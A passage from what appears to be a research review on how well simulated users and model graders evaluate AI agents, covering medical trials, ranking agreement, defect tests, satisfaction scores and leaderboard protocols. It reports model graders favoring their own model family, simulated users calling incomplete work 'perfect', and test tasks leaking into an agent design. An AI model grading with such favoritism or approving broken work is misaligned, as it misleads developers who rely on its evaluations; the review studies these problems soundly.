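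| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For conditions, the simulation showed no sign of predicting the human results, but with only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest relationship.

The slopes for the course of action are somewhat more encouraging than they look, because in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated participants were right either every time or never. A slope of 0.33 means that people were right roughly 33 percentage points more often in scenarios the simulated participants always solved than in those they never solved. The slope could approach 1 only if real people were also nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The simulation therefore gave some indication of which decisions were hard, but it could not be used to estimate how many people would get them right.

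This lack of variation is the clearest fault of the simulation. Ten runs of GPT-4o with the same prompt are closer to one person repeating the task ten times than to ten different people. About 60 people handled each scenario with each model, and they differed in what they mentioned, what they asked and which advice they believed. One participant deliberately held back symptoms to test the model's suggestions.

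Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical assistants with real users before releasing them to the public. Their results strongly support this for the kind of simulator they used. But they tested only one user model, with one short prompt and no personas, so the experiment doesn't show that every simulator would fail.

### Newer models and better simulated patients

The three models in the trial were current in 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people would benefit.

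MedRoundsQA shows that newer models still lose much of their accuracy when they have to collect the information themselves. Kimi-K2.5 correctly diagnosed 72.0 percent of cases from the full record and 41.9 percent in conversation. The figures were 64.7 and 31.2 percent for GLM-5, and 63.5 and 24.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all fifteen agents, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points. Mohamed and colleagues consider this consistent with the Oxford trial.

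On 60 difficult cases in MedRoundsQA, three resident physicians reached the right diagnosis 48.3 percent of the time. Five agents questioning the same simulated patient averaged 26.7 percent, although they asked more questions. The information was evidently available to someone who knew what to ask, so the simulated patient isn't the main obstacle. The agents' lower score corresponds to the first drop in the Oxford trial, where the model had incomplete information. MedRoundsQA provides no evidence about the second drop, because its conversations end with the agent's diagnosis and the patient never has to decide what to do.

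VeriSim has the same limitation. Its forgetful and rambling patients resemble the participants who left out symptoms, but they don't have to choose between an agent's suggestions. To reproduce the Oxford results, a simulator would also have to overlook correct advice about as often as people do. DischargeBench comes closer because it tests what the patient has understood, but Jang and colleagues haven't yet compared its scores with those of real patients.

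### What expert ratings of realism can show

Researchers often ask clinicians whether a simulated patient seems realistic. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues did this for psychiatric interviews in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026). They converted clinical cases into patient profiles, each with a life story, personality traits and a list of facts. Each fact has a disclosure level, which determines whether the patient volunteers it, mentions it when the topic comes up, reveals it only when asked directly, or withholds it at first because it is sensitive.

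Two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients based on 30 cases. Each patient had two versions, both simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra. One used the new profile, and the other had only the original case and an instruction to play the patient. Each expert interviewed one version of every case without knowing which it was.

| Result | Original case | Structured profile |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality (out of 5) | 3.83 | 4.50 |
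| Authenticity (out of 5) | 3.47 | 4.50 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the case | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Interviews with excessive disclosure | 11 | 3 |
| Interviews with artificial expression | 12 | 2 |
| Interviews with unsupported facts | 2 | 1 |

These ratings are good evidence that the structured patients avoid obvious faults, such as telling their whole story at once or talking like a clinician, because experts are well placed to notice such faults. The ratings don't show that an agent would score the same with these patients as with real ones, and Mohammadi and colleagues say that the study doesn't establish equivalence to real patients.

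A simulated patient can also seem realistic because it fits the expert's picture of a disorder. The language model that wrote the profiles had the diagnosis and could add experiences that fit it, which may have given extra clues. The match in 29 of 30 interviews may therefore be partly due to cases that were clearer than those in a clinic.

A simulated patient can be rated highly for realism even when it invents symptoms. In VeriSim, the simulator with no checks invented symptoms most often but was rated most realistic, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the fully checked version. An invented symptom can sound natural to someone who isn't comparing it with the patient's record.

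Rating one conversation at a time also doesn't show whether a set of simulated patients varies as much as real ones. In DischargeBench, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and agreed in at least 91 percent of their ratings that each trait was portrayed properly. Those ratings don't measure how many real patients are distrustful. Liao and colleagues consider it a strength that SAPS behaved more consistently than the people who acted as patients in their test. But such consistency can be a weakness when the goal is to predict how people will do, as in the Oxford trial.

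Mohammadi and colleagues also interviewed 101 adult volunteers. The simulated patients all had a diagnosis on file, but two psychologists who read the volunteers' interviews concluded that 58 of the 101 didn't support any final diagnosis, either because information was missing or because the person didn't meet the criteria. An agent that talks to the public must be able to recognize such cases.

The researchers compared two ways of using GPT-5.6 Terra to draw conclusions from these interviews. One was a simple prompt, and the other used a reference tool and a structured report. In the 43 interviews for which the psychologists proposed a diagnosis, the simple prompt included the right one in 36 cases and the structured method in 37. In the other 58, the simple prompt correctly withheld a diagnosis in 27 cases and the structured method in 39. A test with only simulated patients who had a known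 disorder would have missed most of this difference, however realistic the patients seemed.

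## Whether simulated users rank and grade agents correctly

A developer choosing between agents mainly needs to know which one is best. A simulator that gets every agent's success rate wrong can still be useful if it ranks the agents correctly. *Ranking agreement* is how closely the ranking from simulated users matches a reference ranking, such as one from real users.

Suppose three agents had these success rates:

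| Agent | With people | With simulator 1 | With simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 64% | 52% |
| C | 45% | 60% | 57% |

Simulator 1 overstates every rate by 14 or 15 points but ranks the agents correctly. Simulator 2 is closer to the human figures on average but swaps B and C, because it raises C's rate by 12 points and B's by only 2. That 10-point difference exceeds the real gap of 5 points. A simulator keeps two agents in the right order as long as it doesn't favor the worse one by more than the real gap. In *Rufus-Air*, two agents changed places in this way when a different model played the customer.

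Two common measures summarize ranking agreement. Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench, compares the agents in pairs. Simulator 2 has two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so

$$\tau = \frac{2 - 1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

Spearman's ρ uses the difference $d_i$ between each agent's two ranks. For simulator 2, these differences are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0 + 1 + 1)}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

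Both measures are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and they average 0 for random orders. With few agents, a high value can easily be luck, since a random order of three agents has a one in six chance of being correct.

### Tutors and writing assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares how simulated and real users rank language models. The real users were 107 paid crowdworkers, who had 909 conversations with nine models. In about half of the conversations, the model tutored the worker through a mathematics problem. In the rest, it helped the worker write an e-mail or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. The workers chose their own problem or topic and afterwards rated the model from 1 to 10. The researchers also recorded whether the tutored workers reached the right answer and how those who had writing help rated the finished document.

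GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same model and rated the result on the same scale. In some versions, the simulator received a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from the worker's real conversation. A profile could cover what the person knew or wanted, their writing habits, and their style of interaction, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the simulated and human ratings, using the best type of profile for each task. The 27 groups are the nine models at three difficulty levels or with three types of document.

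| Ratings compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, interaction style | Writing, no profile | Writing, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Averages of 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Averages of nine models | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues focus on the 27 groups, where profiles clearly helped. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the user model, the writing correlation rose further, to 0.74. The best profile raised the correlation for the quality of the finished documents from 0.70 to 0.81. A simulated tutoring conversation with a profile cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

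The last row matters most to someone choosing a model, and it looks quite different. In tutoring, the simulator ranked the nine models almost perfectly without a profile. The figure is lower with a profile only because a few models changed places, which is little evidence that profiles do harm. In writing, none of the simulators Dou and colleagues tried scored above 0.47.

The writing result probably reflects how close the models were more than how well the simulator works. People gave seven of the nine models average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. When two people used the same model on the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point 41.9 percent of the time, which suggests that a single rating has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. An average over 51 conversations would then have a standard error of about 0.18, and seven equally good models would typically span 0.5 points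 by chance. The observed span was 0.37, so there may have been no real order among these seven for the simulator to reproduce. The simulator correctly identified the one model that people clearly disliked, Phi-3 medium. The correlation computed from ratings instead of ranks was above 0.9 even without a profile.

The profiles may make the simulator look better than it is. Each one came from a conversation with a particular model, and the simulator then talked to that same model. A worker with a poor tutor may seem confused or frustrated in the transcript. A simulator that follows the resulting profile could produce another bad conversation even if it can't tell a good tutor from a bad one. Dou and colleagues later compared 18 models using the same set of profiles for each, which avoids this problem. However, many of those models had no human ratings to check against.

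Sounding like a person did little to make a simulator's ratings match human ratings. In tutoring, the most convincing simulator combined a profile of writing habits with a limit on message length. A judge model's accuracy at picking out the real person was within 5.1 points of the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings over the 27 groups. A simulator given a profile of interaction style was easier to tell from a person, with the judge 14.5 points from 50 percent, but its correlation was higher, at 0.77.

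### Ten deliberate defects

Developers often have no human ranking, so they rely on scores for the simulator itself, such as the User-Sim Index of Zhou and colleagues or the User Fidelity Score. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall when a simulator gets worse. They used real sessions in which people worked with an agent on apps, games, designs and other products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each session into a profile of the user's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then simulated that user with a newly assigned agent, once normally and once with a deliberate defect in the simulation.

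The researchers adapted three existing sets of metrics to these sessions and tested them on ten defects. SimulatorArena's metrics cover resemblance to real messages and ratings of the agent. In *VISTA* (2026), a simulation toolkit, human annotators rate whether a simulated user sounds human, follows the conversation and keeps to its goal, while automatic scores check consistency with the user's profile, knowledge and goal. *SWE-Together*, a test of coding agents by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), checks whether the simulated user covers the original user's requests without adding new ones. The researchers counted a defect as caught by a set of metrics if at least one of the set's scores reliably fell.

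| Defect in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses one chosen agent's errors and praises it more warmly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied because the original agent did badly | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Approves broken or incomplete work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops after about half as many messages as the real user | Missed | Missed | Caught |
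| States all requirements in the first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Has no list of requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Helps the agent debug its code | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switches to another language | Caught | Caught | Missed |

SimulatorArena's metrics caught six defects, VISTA's five and SWE-Together's six. None of them caught favoritism, the defect that most directly distorts a ranking.

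When the researchers combined each set's metrics into a single score, all three scores tended to be higher for the defective user, which approved broken work, than for the normal one. A user who accepts everything stays polite and on topic, which is much of what these metrics reward. SWE-Together also counts corrections and frustration as bad signs. That makes sense for grading a coding agent, but when used to grade the simulator, it favors users who never complain.

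Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of metrics with three levels. The first is ranking agreement. The second compares simulated and real users as groups, for example in how often they report bugs, how they react to errors and how much of the task information they provide. The third measures whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and character of the person it portrays. By the same rule, these metrics detected all ten defects.

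The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the researchers chose the defects themselves. They say that gaps in the other metrics motivated their new metrics, which include scores for goals, requirements and character, and some of the defects change exactly those things. Their set also has eight families of scores to VISTA's three, which gives it more chances for at least one score to fall. Defects chosen by someone else would be a fairer test.

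The new metrics detected one defect, favoritism, that SimulatorArena's measure narrowly missed. Favoritism lowered Kendall's τ by 0.04 in the new metrics, which counted as a reliable drop. It lowered the corresponding SimulatorArena measure by 0.03, but the confidence interval just reached zero, so that drop did not count as reliable.

The metrics differed more clearly in a second test. When every conversation with the favored agent was defective, the new ranking score was higher for the unaffected set of conversations 99 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best of the older metrics. When only one in ten of those conversations was defective, the new score was right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Mild or occasional favoritism could therefore still go unnoticed.

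The defects may also have been hard to see in the conversations themselves. Two human readers tried to pick the defective conversation from each pair and scored only 56 percent, with half credit for "unsure". Even when the user had switched languages, they scored 68 percent. A user with no list of requirements still began with the real person's opening message, which may have stated many of them. In some of the misses in the table, the defect may therefore have hardly changed the conversation.

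### Six simulators in real work sessions

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then applied their metrics to six simulators in 351 of the real sessions, which involved 348 users and 23 languages. Three simulators used the researchers' own profiles with different user models. The others were MIMESIS-9B and the simulators from SimulatorArena and τ²-bench. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

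| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Resemblance to users as a group | Faithfulness to each user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena (GPT-5-mini) | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profiles with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profiles with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench (GPT-4.1) | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

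SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the agents most accurately but was not the most faithful on either of the other measures. MIMESIS-9B ranked them least accurately, although it had come closest to real people's success rates on τ-bench. Its ranking may have been worse partly because it received only a goal and the agent's text, whereas the profile-based simulators could also inspect the files the agent produced.

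The gap in ranking agreement between the top two simulators is small. Of the 36 pairs formed by the nine agents, SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 in the right order (Kendall's τ = 0.67) and the profiles with Sonnet 5 put 26 (τ = 0.44). The two also used different user models, so the gap could come from SimulatorArena's method or its model. Faithfulness to each user may still matter for ranking, since the other five simulators come in almost the same order for faithfulness as for ranking agreement.

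A simulated user can hide differences between agents. In one session, the real user wanted a complete package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. The researchers tested two agents with the same simulated user, and the image-generation tool failed for both. One agent drew the images in code and delivered both files. The other supplied only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator, and its workspace was empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

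Another simulated user did part of the agent's work. The real person wanted an aiming overlay for a computer game and complained, "yea dude its just like not updating". The simulated user identified a bug, named the file it was in and proposed the fix. An agent that can't find its own bugs would look better with this user than with the real person. GPT-5.6 Terra, the user model in this example, included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did.

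It can be hard to tell whether a simulated user has been faithful to the real one. In a third session, the real user chose alternate history as the subject of a YouTube channel, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The simulated user scored full marks on VISTA's and SWE-Together's goal measures, but the new metric recorded a major change of goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the older metrics. But the real user had asked the agent to suggest a subject and then picked one they liked, so a user talking to a different agent could reasonably choose a different one.

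### When the user's reaction is the score

Unlike τ-bench, some tests use the simulated user's satisfaction rating as the score. The simulator can then distort the result both by changing the conversation and by rating it too high or too low.

The ranking in the study by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues works this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's reactions, and an agent's score is

$$\frac{N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}}{N_{\text{reactions}} + N_{\text{stop}}}$$

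where $N_{\text{stop}}$ counts the ends of sessions, and reactions that extend or redirect the work add only to the denominator. An agent that delivers nothing but hears that its work is "perfect" can thus earn the same credit as one that delivers the files.

The formula also counts the end of a session in the agent's favor, whatever the reason. If a user corrects the agent three times and then leaves, the score is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5. If the user gives up after a single correction, the score is (1 − 1)/2, or 0. An agent that drives users away quickly could therefore outscore one that keeps them working on the problem.

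The reference ranking has the same weakness. It comes from about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent, but those users didn't rate the agents for this purpose. The same Claude model labeled their reactions, and the researchers applied the same formula. If the model mislabels a curt "ok" as approval, it may do so for both real and simulated users, and both rankings would then contain the same error. High agreement between the rankings shows that simulated users' reactions to the nine agents, as labeled by Claude, are much like those of real users, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked agent did the best work.

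Real users' satisfaction may itself be a poor guide to success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined this by comparing τ²-bench's automatic reward with three kinds of grades, using the benchmark's simulated retail and airline customers. Three human readers rated their satisfaction with 150 conversations. A language model rated the service as a shopper would, without seeing the task or the agent's tool calls. Another, which saw both, rated it as a supervisor would and was told to put policy and resolving the task first.

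| Grader | Failures among conversations it rated satisfactory | Failures in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% |

So a human reader's satisfaction did not indicate that the agent had succeeded. The human figure comes from only 40 satisfactory conversations, 23 of which had failed, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and satisfaction and success could still be modestly related. But the figure is consistent with a result from real people who played τ-bench customers and believed that most failed tasks had succeeded. In one test with a deliberately weakened agent, a conversation that broke off mid-task received a reward of 0 but an average rating of 4.6 out of 7, the highest of any weakened version.

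The supervisor did much better, probably because it could check what the agent had done, which a simulated customer who sees only the chat can't do.

Users can also have good reason to give a successful agent a low rating. In SimulatorArena's tutoring conversations, workers taught by Phi-3 medium reached the right answer 78.8 percent of the time, the highest rate of the nine models, but gave it the second-lowest rating. Dou and colleagues report that the Phi-3 models sometimes gave away the solution in their first message. They excluded those conversations, but the model may have given away solutions later in others, which would justify a low rating from a worker who wanted to learn.

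### Favoritism toward related models

A language model may prefer text written by itself or by a related model. If the simulated user also grades the agent, this could give some agents an advantage that has nothing to do with their work. Bodhwani and colleagues looked for such favoritism by having Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 grade the same conversations. GPT-5.5 was stricter overall, so they compared the gap between the two graders for Claude agents with the gap for all other agents:

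$$(\text{Opus} - \text{GPT})_{\text{Claude agents}} - (\text{Opus} - \text{GPT})_{\text{other agents}} = 0.75$$

On a seven-point scale, Opus's ratings minus GPT-5.5's were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. For a second pair of raters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the difference was 0.67 points.

Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as Claude models favoring their own family. But the calculation can't show which grader is responsible, because the result would be the same if the GPT models marked Claude agents down or favored OpenAI's agents, which were also tested. Comparing each grader's grades with the automatic reward, separately for each family of agents, would help settle the question. Either way, a developer who requires a minimum grade could approve an agent with one grader and reject it with the other.

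Dou and colleagues found no such favoritism among five graders. GPT-4o rated its own tutor highest, but three of the other graders also ranked that tutor first. A shift as small as the one in GAUGE might be hard to detect this way, because the best model will come first whether or not its own grade is inflated.

These tests concern models that read and grade a finished conversation. A simulated customer might also help related agents during the conversation, for example by writing in a way they find easier to understand. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-5.4 as the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correlation between the supervisor's ranking of the agents and the ranking by reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. They conclude that the ranking doesn't depend on an affinity between simulator and agent. But a customer who made the task easier for related agents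 would tend to raise both their grades and their rewards, so the two rankings could still agree. A better test would compare each agent's rewards with the two customers.

### Agents that are nearly equal

Bodhwani and colleagues show that, despite a correlation of 0.94, using the supervisor's grades to decide which agent to release can be misleading when the agents have similar success rates. They tested 25 agents, made from 14 models, most of them at two temperature settings, which gives 300 pairs. In 87 pairs, the two success rates were less than 10 points apart, and the supervisor preferred the agent with the lower reward in 27 of them, or 31 percent. It did so in less than 1 percent of the other 213 pairs, or about two pairs.

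The supervisor was therefore wrong about only about 29 of 300 pairs, and nearly all its mistakes were in close comparisons. Guessing would get half of the close pairs wrong, so its grades were still better than guessing there. But a developer choosing between two versions of a good agent is usually comparing a close pair. Among the 11 best agents, the correlation between grades and rewards was only 0.25 to 0.51, depending on the grader, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. A high correlation over a wide range of agents mostly shows that the grader can tell strong agents from weak ones, which is usually easy.

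Averaging the grades of four models produced the same number of mistakes as using the best single grader, because the models tended to misjudge the same pairs. The error rate on close pairs fell to 14.8 percent when pairs whose grades differed by less than the margin of error were left unranked and excluded from the count.

The reward can't always rank similar agents correctly either. With about 150 conversations per agent, two agents whose true success rates differ by 5 points would be ranked in the wrong order roughly one time in five. The reward also comes from simulated conversations, so GAUGE shows how well a model can grade those conversations but doesn't show whether real customers would have produced the same ranking.

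### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

A simulator could match an agent's success rate with real people and still rank other agents badly if the agent fails for different reasons in the simulation. Kantharuban and Mueller give an example from their reruns of τ-bench tasks that real people had attempted. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user model and personas that the RealUserSim method had extracted from real chats, the agent's success rate was within 5 points of its rate with real people, compared with a 9-point gap under the default prompt.

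However, the share of failures caused by the customer differed from the human share by 38 points. Real people caused about 21 percent, so the simulated customers must have caused about 59 percent. The simulated customers apparently made many mistakes but also made the task easier in other ways, and the two effects nearly canceled out. There is no reason to expect them to cancel out for another agent. An agent that is good at catching customers' mistakes would benefit much more from that skill with these simulated customers than with real ones.

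With the default prompt, the customer's share of failures was only 8 percentage points from the share with real people, and the agent's own failures were also more like those with real people. About 24 percent of the agent's failures would have to change type, for example from a wrong tool call to an unnecessary transfer, to match the human pattern. With newly generated users from Kantharuban and Mueller's method, 18 percent would have to change.

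Their method also transferred to SimulatorArena's writing task, where a model graded the finished documents from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the grades of documents written with the method's simulated users differed from those written with the matching real users by an average of 2.21 points. The average difference for RealUserSim was 5.80 points. When two people did the same task, their documents' grades differed by 0.85 to 1.48 points.

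Kantharuban and Mueller had data from human τ-bench conversations with only one agent, so they couldn't test whether a simulator that more closely reproduces one agent's successes and failures also ranks several agents correctly.

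## When scores from different test protocols can be compared

A developer choosing between two agents may find one agent's score in a laboratory's report and the other's on a leaderboard. The two tests may have used different simulated customers, task versions and numbers of runs. These are all part of the *protocol*, which is everything in a test except the agent. If the protocols differ, the gap between the scores reflects that difference as well as the difference between the agents.

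### The parts of a score

A simple model treats a score as a sum. If agent *i* attempts task set *t* with simulator *j*, its score is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu + A_i + U_j + T_t + I_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all combinations, and $A_i$ is how far agent $i$ is above or below that average. The simulator effect $U_j$ and the task effect $T_t$ each raise or lower every agent's score equally. The *interaction effect* $I_{ij}$ is the additional amount by which simulator $j$ raises or lowers the score of agent $i$ in particular. The last term is random variation.

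Suppose one laboratory tests agent 1 with simulator 1 and another tests agent 2 with simulator 2, on the same tasks. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$Y_{11} - Y_{22} = (A_1 - A_2) + (U_1 - U_2) + (I_{11} - I_{22}) + (\varepsilon_{11} - \varepsilon_{22})$$

Only the first bracket concerns the agents alone. The comparison is *confounded* because the two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the simulators. More runs would shrink the last bracket but none of the others. If the task versions differ, the gap also includes $T_1 - T_2$.

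If both laboratories use simulator 1, the gap becomes

$$Y_{11} - Y_{21} = (A_1 - A_2) + (I_{11} - I_{21}) + (\varepsilon_{11} - \varepsilon_{21})$$

When two agents are tested with the same simulator, any effect it has equally on both scores, however large, cancels out in the comparison. The simulator can still skew the comparison by helping or hurting one agent more than the other. The result therefore shows which agent does better with that simulator, and another simulator or a real customer might favor the other agent.

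Swapping users with a single agent measures $(U_1 - U_2) + (I_{11} - I_{12})$, and can't separate the users' general effect from their effect on that particular agent. Seshadri and colleagues, who used only a GPT-4o agent, acknowledge that they can't assess whether simulators affect stronger or weaker agents differently. Jain and Sandhu list testing a second agent as future work. If a change of simulator raised one agent's score by 15 points, it may have a different effect on another agent, so subtracting 15 points from the other agent's score is not a valid correction.

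### A table in which the order reverses

*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on a Korean language model, has the data to show both a nearly pure simulator effect and a large interaction. It gives τ²-bench scores for that model and for GPT-5.1, each as the agent, with two user models:

| Domain | User model | HyperCLOVA | GPT-5.1 | HyperCLOVA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 78.1% | −6.5 |
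| Retail | GPT-5.1 | 67.2% | 73.6% | −6.4 |
| Telephone | GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 80.9% | −15.8 |
| Telephone | GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 81.2% | +11.1 |

In retail, changing the simulator lowered both agents' scores by about 4.5 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. Either simulator can be used to compare these two agents, provided both scores come from the same one. Taking HyperCLOVA's score from the first row and GPT-5.1's from the second would give a gap of only 2 points.

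In telephone support, the order reverses. The four scores average 79.9 percent. Averaged over the two simulators, HyperCLOVA lies 1.2 points below that figure and GPT-5.1 lies 1.2 above it. Averaged over the two agents, scores are 6.9 points below it with the GPT-4.1 customer and 6.9 above it with the GPT-5.1 customer. If those were the only effects, HyperCLOVA would have scored 71.8 percent with the GPT-4.1 customer. Its actual score was 6.7 points lower, and that remainder is the interaction:

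$$79.9 - 1.2 - 6.9 - 6.7 = 65.1$$

With the GPT-5.1 customer, the last two terms change sign and the sum is 92.3. For GPT-5.1 as the agent, the interaction has the opposite sign in each case. The interaction therefore shifts the gap between the agents by 13.4 points in either direction, while their average difference is only 2.4 points. Whenever this shift is larger than the average difference, which agent scores higher depends on the simulator.

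Chance is unlikely to explain the 26.9-point change in the gap. Even if each score came from a single run of the 114 telephone tasks, the change would have a standard error of about 7 points. The gap may have changed because the customer has to operate the phone in this domain. If GPT-4.1, playing the customer, often misread HyperCLOVA's instructions but followed GPT-5.1's, a better customer would raise only HyperCLOVA's score.

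Interactions can also arise because the agent and the simulator share a model. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle a user's emotions, uses Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulators, and each gave a higher score to its own model. Once the researchers removed those scores, the two rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.93). Leaving out agents that share a model with the simulator is easy, but it removes only this kind of interaction.

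### What leaderboards require and record

Sierra's submission rules for τ²-bench require results on all tasks in the retail, airline and telephone domains, with the same user model and settings for all of them. The rules don't specify which user model to use, so two valid entries can use different ones. The example commands use GPT-4.1 as the user model and run each task four times. According to the documentation of EvalScope, another evaluation tool, entries on the official board typically use the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The example command in Sierra's code for the original benchmark, *tau-bench*, uses GPT-4o.

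Sierra set up its leaderboard because laboratories rarely published the prompts, settings and computing budgets behind their scores. According to Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement, each entry links to its experimental data, and an entry that includes the complete conversations counts as "verified" after independent validation. Verification confirms that the agent achieved the score under the stated protocol, but it doesn't make the score comparable with other entries, which may have used a different simulated user.

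The tasks have changed as well. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* reports that Sierra audited the simulators in every domain for τ²-bench, so even a retail score from τ²-bench comes from a different protocol than one from τ-bench. The τ³-bench release notes list more than 75 further corrections to airline, retail and banking tasks, which remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and fix constraints that no agent could satisfy. The full task set is called "base" in both τ²-bench and τ³-bench, so that name doesn't identify the version.

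Two Princeton University pages show how much the task version can change an agent's score. The same agent scored 51.6 percent in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7 percent in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The clean version leaves out 24 of the 50 original tasks, which, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, have known faults such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. If both scores come from the same runs, the agent passed about 34 percent of the faulty tasks. Its rank for overall reliability barely changed, from fifth to fourth of 13 agents. For this agent, the change of tasks acted mostly like $T_t$, which greatly distorts comparisons between agents, but only if they attempt different tasks.

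Princeton's older *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists each agent's accuracy, cost and number of runs, but not the user model. Each of the 26 entries comes from a single run. The top two agents scored 56 percent and the next two 54 percent, a difference of one task in 50. Two equally good agents would typically differ by about 10 points on such a test. On the matching *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard, first and second place are also one task apart, out of 115. Although Princeton had reproduced the listed results, it removed one agent design in December 2025 because the design's worked examples contained tasks from the test.

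Scoring code is part of the protocol too. Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's reward function resets the shop's database to work out the right answer and never restores it. The benchmark's own program isn't affected, because it uses a reading from before the reset. Chen's program scored each conversation again after the reset, so it compared the right answer with itself. Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 conversations from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. The losses differed because the error had let nearly every conversation pass the database check, which raised scores most for the agents with the most real failures.

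Chen also had the simulated customer write in another language. The overall success rate did not clearly change, but the rate at which one agent's conversations broke down changed by a factor of two to ten. Two protocols can therefore produce similar average success rates even when a particular agent's conversations break down much more often under one of them.

### What laboratories report

*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* is unusually informative because it names the user model and repeats the test with a second one. *Rufus-Air* takes the scores of six other models from published sources and lists the source of each in an appendix. For τ²-bench, the independent tester Artificial Analysis used Qwen3-235B to simulate the customer, while *Rufus-Air* used Claude Sonnet 5. NVIDIA's report and the report on Solar Open, another open model, don't name their user models.

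NVIDIA publishes example settings for its evaluation software. In its *tau2 bench* configuration, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model plays the customer at temperature 0, with three runs per task and a limit of 100 steps. NVIDIA may have used these settings for its report, but readers can't assume it did. The settings differ from Sierra's example in the user model and the number of runs.

Different sources can report considerably different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers of Rufus-Air found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 on Multi-challenge, a different conversational benchmark, in NVIDIA's report but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The owner had replaced the judge and changed 54 questions in February 2026, which may explain the gap. Readers of a table that copied only one of these scores would not see the discrepancy.

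### Four questions about a pair of scores

A reader can check most comparisons by asking:

1. **Did the simulator differ?** This includes its prompt, its settings and the version of the benchmark, as well as the user model. If the source doesn't state them, the answer is unknown.
2. **Is the gap larger than a change of simulator is known to cause?** Such changes have moved scores by almost 30 points in retail and 27 in telephone support, though hardly at all in one small medical test. These ranges come from a few agents, so even a larger gap is only probably real.
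3. **Does the order hold with several simulators?** If nobody has checked, a gap found with a shared simulator may still depend on that simulator.
4. **Is the claim about the benchmark or about people?** Even the best of six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested put 6 of 36 pairs of agents in a different order from real users.

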